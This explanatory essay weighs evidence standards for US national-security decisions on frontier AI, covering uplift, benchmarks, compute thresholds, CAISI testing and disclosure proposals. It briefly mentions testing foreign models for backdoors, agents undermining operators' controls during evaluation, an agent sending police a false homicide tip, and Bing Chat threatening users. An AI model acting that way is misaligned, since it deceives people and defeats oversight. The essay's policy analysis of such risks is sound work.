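# Should the United States base national-security decisions about AI on measured evidence?

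## How the US government assesses the security risks of advanced AI

Since 2023 the United States government has been building its capacity to test advanced AI models for dangers to national security. Testers want to know whether a model could help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems, and whether a model from a rival country hides something malicious. They care most about frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Much of the work falls to a small centre in the Department of Commerce that has been renamed twice.

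Such testing should inform decisions like whether to restrict a new model that a developer is about to release, for instance by limiting who may use it or barring its export. The official making the decision has test scores, the company's statement that its safeguards are adequate, and conflicting opinions from several experts. The official has no data on actual harm from the model, because hardly anybody has had access to it yet and nobody has used it in an attack. For the worst cases, such as a man-made epidemic, everyone hopes there will never be such data. The decision will therefore rest partly on inference.

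Washington does restrict models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, after a dispute involving those models and the Pentagon, according to a UPI report that Financial Express relays in *Who is Arvind Raman?*

### The basic terms

A *threat model* describes who would cause a harm, what steps they would take, and how AI would help them. Officials worried about attacks on hospitals, for example, might describe a moderately skilled criminal gang that asks an AI model to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's billing software, has it write code to exploit the flaw, and then locks the hospital's records for ransom. Setting out the steps this way lets testers try some of them.

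A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do. For example, a tester might give the model fifty billing programs, each with one planted flaw, and count how many flaws it finds. The result measures the model's ability to find such flaws, but not how many criminal gangs would use the model this way.

The score also depends on *elicitation*, the tester's work to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget. A model that finds ten flaws when it can only read the code may find forty once it can run the programs and try again after each failure. A low score can therefore mean a weak model or inadequate elicitation, and the score alone doesn't show which. A high score can also mislead, because the model may have seen the answers in its training data. The usual remedy is a *held-out test*, whose questions the tester keeps private so that no model can have trained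 on them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Commerce Department's testing centre, uses this approach in a testbed it launched in July 2026, which evaluates models on sequestered data, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Some rules replace testing with a *proxy*, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. A rule that covered every model above a certain amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) would use compute as a proxy for danger. Developers can get that number from their own records, but two models with the same compute can differ considerably in how much harm they could do to a hospital.

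Even a perfect capability score doesn't measure how much a model helps the person using it. *Uplift* is how much better a person performs a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise use. If 30 out of 100 novices finish a task with the model and 20 out of another 100 finish it with only a search engine, the uplift is ten percentage points. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what existing technology and other available models already make possible. If 28 of the first 100 novices would have finished the task with a model that anyone can download, keeping the new model off the market prevents very little, despite its ten-point uplift over a search engine.

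The two ideas overlap, but uplift is about performance at a task and marginal risk is about harm in the world, so marginal risk also depends on how many people would try and on what would stop them. As a rough formula:

added harm per year ≈ attempts per year × rise in the chance of success × damage per success

If there are twenty attempts a year and the model raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%, it adds, on average, one successful attack every five years. The formula assumes that the model does not also lead more people to try, which it might. Tests can provide some evidence about the rise in the chance of success, but almost none about the number of attempts.

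### What counts as evidence

The most direct way to measure uplift is a trial with people. Paskov, Wei and colleagues, in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, describe such studies as measuring how AI changes human performance relative to a status quo, typically through a randomized controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the model. The groups then differ only by luck and by the model, so if the gap between them is larger than luck would plausibly produce, the model probably caused it. That is strong evidence about those people and that task, but the volunteers are not terrorists, the task has to be a harmless stand-in for the real one, and a newer model may be out before the results are. Paskov and colleagues consider the underlying methods well established but their fit with frontier AI underexamined. Government guidance is new and still in draft. On 24 November 2026 NIST opened a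 first public draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, for comment until 22 February ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's new term for AI).

Benchmarks are far more common because they are inexpensive. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer can mark, so a tester can run it on a new model within hours and compare the result with last year's. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST thinks benchmarks work for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and work less well for tasks that are subjective, changing or have a human in the loop. By that standard, a benchmark suits a coding exercise but not a months-long collaboration between a model and someone planning a poisoning. NIST's draft also asks evaluators, before they choose a test, to write down what they are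 trying to measure and how they will use the result. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice that accompanied the draft, NIST describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". The questions it lists as open include how much a result depends on the choice of prompt and how an evaluator can tell what share of a test the model saw in training.

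NIST distinguishes between benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed list of questions, and generalized accuracy, its expected performance across the wider population of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). Security officials nearly always want the generalized figure, which is less certain. A model that answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly has a benchmark accuracy of 80% on that run. If the questions were a random draw from the wider population, the standard error of the generalized figure would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of about 72% to 88%. Test writers seldom draw their questions at random, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

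In a simulated attack, testers put the model into a mock computer network as an *agent*, a system that takes actions such as running programs instead of only answering questions, and watch how far it gets. This can show whether the model can string many steps together, which separate questions cannot test. However, a mock network may lack the alert defenders that real networks have at least some of the time. Simulated attacks are also harder to mark than separate questions. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A check of the final booking might count the task as solved but miss a huge mistake that a review of every step would have found. He says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even in cases this simple.

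Incident records have the advantage of documenting real events. The Associated Press mentions an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. One such case shows that this can happen, but estimating how often it happens would require knowing how many agents ran without trouble and how many incidents went unreported. Federal guidance on such incidents is voluntary. Executive Gov reports that in autumn 2026 the Commerce centre, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten practices for cases in which an agent, without instruction, undermines its operator's controls during training or evaluation. The recommended steps include notifying the government. If a harm has never occurred, incident records can't show whether it is impossible or a year away.

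Intelligence agencies can gather evidence of intentions, which laboratories cannot. An intercepted message or an informant may reveal that a particular group is trying to use a model for a particular purpose, which bears directly on the number of attempts in the formula above. But agencies learn mostly about the people they already watch, and they can rarely publish their evidence without exposing how they got it, so outsiders have to take their conclusions on trust.

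When no measurements exist, officials can ask experts for forecasts. A panel of virologists can estimate the chance that novices using an AI model would succeed at a particular step, and the spread of their estimates indicates how unsettled the question is. If they have all read the same two or three trials, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. There is also hardly any way to check forecasts of rare catastrophes afterwards.

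The remaining approach is historical analogy. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with test dummies into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. The comparison shows what a mature testing regime looks like, but it is a poor guide to the size of the risk. Regulators can check crash-test results against the accidents that happen every day, and a car, unlike an AI model, doesn't show new abilities when its user rewords a request.

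### Who does the assessing

The government's testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute. According to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, the institute was founded after the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI tasked it with devising measures that businesses could use to test systems before public launch. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In his announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", which could have signalled an end to the security testing.

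The 2025 mandate made CAISI industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It also put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The mandate does not define "demonstrable", an important omission because the word could mean either a capability that testers can show in a laboratory or a harm that has already occurred in the world. CAISI must also examine foreign models, including for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control or enter a system). According to NIST, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, in April 2026. It later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June.

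The centre's third name came from an order Trump signed in late September 2026, which has federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that, for now, the order defines the new term as the same technologies the old one covered in law. It therefore differs from researchers' use of "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability. CAISI became CAISSI, and its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats the 2025 mandate almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

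That mandate does not let CAISI compel a developer to hand over a model or stop a release. It works through voluntary agreements, and by the summer of 2026 it was working with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements that NIST announced on 5 May 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after public release, and they support testing in classified environments.

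NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This is the centre's own count, and it doesn't show how thorough each evaluation was or what it found. The announcement also says, perhaps more tellingly, that developers "frequently" supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses every question about nerve agents, testers can measure only its refusals. They need a version that answers such questions to find out what the model knows and what a person who got around the refusals could extract.

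CAISI does not have all the necessary expertise in-house, and much of that expertise is secret. In November 2024 the institute set up and chaired a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Pentagon (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department (with ten national laboratories), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. They jointly develop test methods, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which experts play the attacker, in fields from nuclear and biological security to critical infrastructure.

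The centre receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American centre has also had trouble keeping a director. One lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months after taking over. Arvind Raman, who heads the parent institute, has been acting director since. It is less clear who directs the staff day to day. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Associated Press wrote in November that officials had been asked to report informally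 to a White House office. It also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

Other bodies also assess models. Developers test their own models against capability thresholds they set themselves, and some hire outside evaluation firms, whose access the developers can limit. UK AISI has worked with the American centre. Inside the US government, Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified threshold of cyber capability. A White House group called the Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to the risks of advanced AI.

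### Three positions

A decision is *evidence-led* when someone has measured or observed its main factual premises and stated the remaining assumptions. There are three main views on how far security decisions about AI should meet that standard. The first is that the government should measure a danger before restricting a model because of it. The second is that the government should act on incomplete evidence when the possible harm is grave enough, while requiring developers to produce more. The third is that security agencies should assess the risks in secret, because they have information about threats that no public body can have.

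## The case for measuring before restricting

People who want the government to measure first start with the harm a restriction does. When officials keep a model off the market, they may stop a few criminals, but they also stop a hospital's engineers from using it to find flaws in the billing software before anyone else does. That harm is fairly easy to predict, while the benefit can only be estimated, and poorly if nobody has measured the danger.

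A restriction can also address the wrong problem. Suppose officials bar downloads of a model because it answers questions about toxins well, but most would-be poisoners fail because they can't obtain the ingredients. The ban would barely reduce the danger, and officials who thought they had dealt with it might neglect the chemical suppliers. Advocates of measuring first therefore want officials to define the harm, measure how much the model adds to it, and only then choose a response, which may well be a restriction.

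### What would count as good evidence

Twenty computer scientists, lawyers and policy scholars published a detailed academic version of this view in July 2025. They want the evidence behind AI policy to be both credible and actionable. Fields differ on what counts as credible. Health officials generally want randomized trials or observational data, while economic policymakers also accept theoretical models. AI policy hasn't settled on a standard. Evidence is actionable if it helps an official choose between measures. Evidence that a model knows a great deal about viruses may be credible, but an official can't do much with it. Evidence that the model helps with a particular step where a search engine doesn't is more useful, so the scholars emphasize marginal risk, though it is hard to calculate.

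In a biological attack, for example, a model might supply information for one step in a long process that still requires somebody to buy biological materials. Controls on sellers could then reduce both the risk that AI adds and the older risk from people who never use AI. The scholars recommend strengthening such defences, especially where the danger is well documented even without AI.

They also want a way to certify findings, as medicine does with GRADE, a system in which reviewers rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomized trials start at high, and reviewers lower the rating if, for instance, the trials are small, contradict one another or studied the wrong kind of patient. Under such a system, a well-run trial in which novices do a harmless laboratory task with an AI model would start at high and probably drop a level or two, because both the volunteers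 and the task are stand-ins. An official who saw the rating would at least know how much to rely on the trial.

AI has no such system yet. For synthesis, or weighing findings that may conflict, the scholars point to the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, produced by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They found that AI-enabled scams already cause harm, but the evidence on AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks was only partial.

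The scholars acknowledge that people can abuse a demand for evidence. Tobacco companies played up inconclusive studies for years to hold off regulation, and critics of the measure-first view add that a high standard of proof can delay the research needed to meet it. The scholars want officials to speed up the production of evidence by rewarding testing before release, requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protecting outside researchers who break a model's safeguards in good faith. They also favour "if-then" protocols, in which officials decide beforehand which finding will trigger which response. Two officials who disagree about whether a model will ever help a novice make a pathogen can still agree on what to do if a trial shows that it does.

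### How computing power became the target

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that Washington skipped the first step, which is to define the harm. An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The mirage is the belief that the danger grows in proportion to the computing power used to train the model.

Gupta and Reddie trace this belief to the discovery that language models improve fairly predictably as developers increase model size, data and computation. Of these, computation was the most convenient proxy for how advanced a model was. In 2020 the scholar Ben Buchanan argued that it also gave the United States leverage, because the production of advanced chips is concentrated and governments can control their export. Officials can count chips and license shipments, but they can't directly observe or control a terrorist's intentions. Gupta and Reddie think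 policymakers then moved, without justification, from treating computation as a bottleneck for frontier research, which it was, to treating it as a measure of how dangerous a model is.

Their main example is President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A common rule of thumb shows how large that is:

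training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with a trillion parameters would cross the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The order cited the danger that models would help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but the threshold doesn't measure whether a model can do any of these things. Gupta and Reddie write that the logic was "effects-motivated, but the regulatory trigger was input-oriented".

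Gupta and Reddie think the rules on AI exports were politically easier to reverse because they never specified which misuse they were meant to prevent. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that used chip performance and training computation to control the spread of advanced AI abroad. Within four months, under a new president, the department announced that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the Trump administration authorized exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Nobody had to show that a particular misuse had become less likely. The argument is a good one, but it probably overstates what a definition can do, since governments also abandon well-defined rules for commercial reasons. Gupta and Reddie themselves claim only that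 a definition would change what people have to argue about.

They argue that the strategic risk is false reassurance. Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest LLMs, on boards roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, trains software to spot radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. The Chinese companies Tencent and DeepSeek trained strong general models on chips that complied with the export rules. The military examples show that a small model can be part of a weapon, but they are weak evidence about the biological and cyber dangers that the 2023 order named, for which large general models may well matter more. The Tencent and DeepSeek models are ambiguous evidence too, since nobody knows what those companies would have built with unrestricted chips.

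Gupta and Reddie's alternative starts by defining AI as weaponized when somebody intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm or to gain a decisive advantage in conflict, or when it has the "objective immediate capability" to do so. Material help towards such effects also counts. A model that monitors crops and would need substantial retraining to find military targets falls outside the definition. The definition is still very broad. A capable general model that finds software flaws and writes persuasive propaganda could arguably meet it on the day of its release, so telling models apart would depend mostly on the tests.

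Gupta and Reddie want tests of what a model can do rather than what it knows. In a chemical test, the model would have to design a new toxic molecule or a workable way to make one, rather than describe a nerve agent, and evaluators would score the result for predicted toxicity, novelty and feasibility. In a cyber test, evaluators would give the model deliberately flawed code and measure how often and how quickly it produced a working attack. CAISI would design the tests and run them on a secure national computing facility. If a cluster of mid-range chips proved sufficient to automate the discovery of software flaws, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds at once. Gupta and Reddie would therefore keep limits based on computation, provided those limits were derived from measured danger.

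### What can be said for counting operations

The best defence of a compute threshold is that it can be applied early. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it begins, whereas testers can examine a model's abilities only once the model exists. The early estimate gives the government months to find testers and arrange secure access. Clumsy prompts can also make a model look less capable than it is, but they don't affect the compute count.

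A ban based on the proxy would be much harder to justify than the reporting requirement in the 2023 order. Developers of models above the threshold had to report to the government, including on their safety tests, but they did not need permission to release anything. If the proxy wrongly flagged a harmless model, its developer lost some time on paperwork.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy, took this position in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA accepted numerical measures as "a first step to distinguish models that deserve further scrutiny" but warned that any such number would become outdated as algorithms and chips improved. It gave the example of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters but outperforms the older, 70-billion-parameter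 Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. The 2023 order described covered models as having at least tens of billions of parameters, a criterion that only the weaker of the two models met.

Computation would have ranked the two models as near equals, which is closer to the truth than the ranking by parameter count. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens and the large one on about 2 trillion, which by the rule of thumb comes to roughly 7 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²³ operations. Computation is a worse measure for specialized models. NTIA noted that some tools for designing biological molecules have only hundreds of millions of parameters. The order already partly accounted for this with a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

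A count of operations is thus a reasonable way to decide whom to test, but it is a weak reason to restrict anyone. The current administration has moved from counting to testing, at least for cyberattacks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified benchmarking process to decide which models are covered, based on their cyber capabilities. Gupta and Reddie ask for much the same, but they want evaluators to publish their testing methods and aggregate results.

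### The plan of 2024

NTIA's report was also the earliest federal plan to put measurement first. The 2023 order had asked the agency to review open-weight models, whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download. NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence of marginal risk either to justify restricting such models or to conclude "that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future". It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against set thresholds, and act if the risks substantially outweighed the benefits. For each risk, officials would keep a list of warning signs, a threshold for each, and possible responses. NTIA also argued that a ban would prevent researchers from gathering evidence, because they learn about open models by using them.

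Measuring before restricting is harder with open models, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it. NTIA dealt with this by watching closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. New abilities tend to appear in closed models first, and NTIA called the interval before open models catch up the "policymaking runway". If open models usually trail by nine months, for example, officials have nine months to measure a new ability and decide whether to let it spread. This works only if closed developers give testers access and the testers finish in time. It also doesn't protect against misuse of the closed models themselves.

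NTIA admitted two further weaknesses in the plan. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency as saying that, even with perfect predictions of what models could do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". The government also lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them, so much of NTIA's advice was to build that capacity.

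Six months later, on 20 January 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14148 revoked the order that had commissioned the report, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. NTIA's recommendations had no legal force, and it is unclear whether any agency drew up the lists of warning signs and thresholds. But NTIA had counted on the AI Safety Institute to test leading models before and after release, and the institute's successor still does so. Its evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 provide some of the information about open models that NTIA wanted.

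### Whether the government can do the measuring

A rule that the government must measure before it restricts AI depends on the government's ability to measure. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national-security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% had served in the US government or still did. Asked what the national-security community most failed to understand about AI, some described problems with testing, including chronic underinvestment, no independent evaluation process and no reliable way to benchmark frontier models. One respondent wrote that there was "no independent capacity for evaluation". Others worried that officials without technical expertise depend on the companies they are supposed to check, which gives those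 companies a chance to shape policy for profit.

The survey supports a weaker conclusion than the one Cybersecurity Dive reported as a key finding, which was that the government lacks the ability to verify developers' claims. That finding comes from voluntary answers to an open question, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give no percentage for them. The researchers recruited through professional networks, sent 350 invitations and warn that their sample may contain too many people who already see AI as an important policy issue. The survey was also supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the government has no capacity at all. However, CAISI needs developers' consent to access unreleased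 models, so the respondents' complaint about independence is fair.

The respondents rated testing and evaluation as the most effective protection against catastrophic risk, with 74% giving it four or five points out of five (the report also lists this figure as 79%). This doesn't mean they support measuring before restricting. A separate part of the survey had 42 respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, and 85% of them wanted oversight in place before AI systems reach advanced cyber capabilities.

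In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) suggest using the Defense Production Act to reduce the dependence on voluntary cooperation. The Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, lets him survey companies about their capabilities. Every quarter, he could ask the leading AI laboratories what their best models can do, including models they use only internally, and keep the answers confidential. Officials would learn what the companies know, but would still need their own testers to check it. Public money for research is scarce. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite an estimate that private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data for researchers.

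### The fear of slow approval

Some in this camp worry more about too much measurement than about poor measurement. In a June 2026 interview, David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar" and now chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, compared alarm about AI to alarm about climate change and said he saw "very little evidence" for an imminent catastrophe. "We're open to evidence", he added, "if there's actually a problem, we should do something about it", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He opposed an "FDA for AI", an agency that would have to approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He put the American lead over China at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". He acknowledged some danger, describing Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a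 cyber weapon".

The same worry affected Executive Order 14409. Trump pulled an earlier draft on 21 May 2026, reportedly because he feared it would hinder American companies against Chinese competitors (Arnold & Porter, *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight*, 2026). That draft would reportedly have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model before its public release, and the version he signed in June reduced this to 30. The signed order also states that nothing in it authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance, a clause that Holland & Knight (2026) read as a response to concerns about federal review. If Sacks is right about the lead, 90 days would be a third to a half of it, and 30 days a ninth to a sixth. But a delay before release would shorten the lead by that much only if the developer stopped working in the meantime, and it can keep training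 its next model while the government tests this one.

Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that better testing would speed up the adoption of AI rather than slow it, because the armed forces and private companies will hold back from the most powerful models until they trust them to work reliably. This is plausible, particularly for the military, but they don't estimate how much the lack of better testing is delaying adoption.

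By September Sacks wanted the companies to take responsibility. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for the industry to pace its progress, and he told them to go ahead without waiting for a "regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post. He argued that companies whose models enabled a damaging cyberattack would face lawsuits, and that customers already punish unreliable models. Liability gives a company a reason to test, and it doesn't delay harmless models. But courts award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for an epidemic. In the same post Sacks wrote, "I don't see what you see in the lab." He says he is open to evidence, but the companies hold most of it and he would not require them to produce it.

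Those who favor measuring first disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Gupta and Reddie would require anyone who wants to deploy or export an advanced capability to show first that it doesn't materially increase risk. Sacks wants evidence of a problem before the government steps in. An untested model could therefore be released under his rule but not under theirs.

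## The case for acting on incomplete evidence

An official who waits for evidence about an AI model needs someone to produce it, and the company that built the model is best placed to do so. But the company may have no duty to test for a particular danger or to share the results. People who favour acting on incomplete evidence agree that evidence should guide policy. They want the government to act early partly because early rules can require companies to test their models and share what they find.

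### How a demand for proof can block it

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues in detail that waiting for evidence of harm before regulating AI can make that evidence harder to get. Suppose legislators decide to pass no rules on AI until someone shows that it causes grave harm. Showing that would take test results, records of misuse and details of how safeguards performed. Developers hold most of this evidence and have little reason to publish results that might lead to regulation. Legislators could compel them to publish it only by passing a rule, which they have decided not to do until they have the evidence.

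The loop is not strict, because developers publish some of their own tests and outside researchers probe released models. The stronger argument is that the evidence that gets out is skewed. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the choices that had led to it, so other developers couldn't learn from them. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and much of their work depends on the industry. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) puts the private share of the world's AI computing power at nearly 80% and adds that academics' reliance on companies for computing affects which questions they ask. An official who relies only on the existing evidence may therefore overlook dangers that nobody has had the means or the motive to study.

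Casper and colleagues criticize a 2024 article by seventeen scholars who wanted "highly committal" policies to meet a high standard of evidence. They point out that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not list. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the article was wrong. One of the five, Fei-Fei Li, later co-led a report for California that recommends many of the measures Casper and colleagues want.

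### Rules that bring in evidence

They resolve this by separating two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while *process* regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. If scientists know little about an ingredient, that can be a reason to postpone the ban, which might turn out to be pointless, but not the label, which tells people what they are eating.

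Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for AI. Developers would have to register their most capable models with the government, including models they use only internally. They would assess the risks themselves and have an independent assessor do the same, with a report on the assessor's access, methods and findings. After release, they would monitor how people use the model, report on it periodically, and report serious incidents promptly. The law would protect employees who reported violations. Developers would also have to document whether they have a shutdown procedure, though the objective doesn't require them to have one.

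The researchers call these objectives process-based because a developer that met them could still train and release whatever it liked. They call them risk-agnostic because none assumes that a particular danger is real. An official who fears epidemics and one who fears fraud could use the same incident reports, so legislators could pass the rule without deciding who is right. The researchers judged that in February 2025 the United States fully met only one of the 15 objectives, having a government institute for AI.

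Most of the objectives are about keeping records, because companies otherwise have a legal reason not to. Lawyers commonly advise them not to write down the dangers of their products, since anyone who sues may obtain the documents. A developer that must keep records can't protect itself this way. If courts can also compare its records with those of its competitors, as one objective proposes, the developer has a reason to make its precautions at least as good as theirs.

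Paperwork can also take the place of evidence. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI tools for lawyers, describes a law firm whose written policy required staff to verify an AI tool's output but did not specify how much checking the tool and the task needed. A lawyer still filed documents containing the tool's fabrications. A risk assessment of a frontier model could fail in the same way if the law required a document but no particular test. An independent assessor would help if given enough access to check the developer's claims.

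### Tobacco, oil and the space shuttle

Casper and colleagues also appeal to history. In the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies called for more research to delay regulation. The researchers quote a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, an opponent of climate action in 1990, and members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024, and invite readers to guess the source of each quotation. The three are hard to tell apart. But people who ask for more evidence sound much the same whether or not the evidence is really missing, so the resemblance is a poor guide to who is right about AI.

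The tobacco companies' appeals to uncertainty were dishonest because the companies already had the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recounts that robust studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and that the companies' own research confirmed the harm while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. With AI and biological weapons, much of the uncertainty is real, and some developers have raised the alarm themselves. Critics of a draft of the report objected that AI companies have been far more open about safety than tobacco companies were. Bommasani and colleagues don't claim that the motives are the same, but AI developers, like the tobacco companies, know things about their products that the public doesn't and have money at stake. That is a good argument for disclosure, but not evidence that AI is dangerous.

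Tobacco regulation also shows supporters of disclosure that a poor disclosure rule can block a better one. In 1966 the federal government began requiring cigarette packets to carry a single line saying that smoking might be hazardous. Tobacco companies had lobbied for this line instead of a stronger warning, and weak federal rules then overrode tougher state efforts.

The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. Casper and colleagues think the good record contributed to the neglect of safety warnings. A simple calculation shows how little such a record proves. If each flight had a chance *p* of disaster, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would be

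(1 − p)⁹

If the risk of failure on each flight is *p*, the chance of nine safe flights in a row stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 28%, so nine safe flights could not rule out a risk of one in four. A few years without an AI-assisted epidemic are weak evidence of safety for the same reason, and the models have changed over that time. But engineers had warned before the Challenger launch that the rubber seals in the boosters might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them, so Challenger is not really a case of missing evidence.

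The alarm proved justified in all these cases. A fair test of the argument would also include feared technologies that turned out to be safe, but Casper and colleagues give no such examples.

### Predicting harm that nobody has seen

Governor Gavin Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of the largest models. He had said that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The report, published in June 2025, takes a broad view of evidence that includes modelling, simulation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and comparison with historical cases, as well as observed harm. The state has since passed a disclosure law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing it to matter nationally and abroad.

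The report's best example of useful modelling comes from the oil industry. ExxonMobil researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. Officials with access to that work could have acted before most of the warming occurred.

Bommasani and colleagues also point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. This is true, and the reason is that physicists can calculate the energy. Splitting one uranium nucleus releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, and a kilogram of uranium-235 contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei. If all of them split, the energy would be

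2.6 × 10²⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 8 × 10¹³ joules

or about as much as 20,000 tons of TNT. There is no comparable calculation that starts with a model's size and training data and ends with what a novice could do with its help.

The nuclear comparison still applies to one factor in the harm a model adds, which is the damage a successful attack does. Past epidemics show what a pathogen can do, so nobody needs to wait for an AI-assisted epidemic to know that it would be terrible. But no established theory predicts how much a model raises the chance of success, which depends on the model, the person and the laboratory. Nobody can deduce the number of attempts from how the technology works either, just as nobody can deduce from the physics of fission whether a government will use its bombs.

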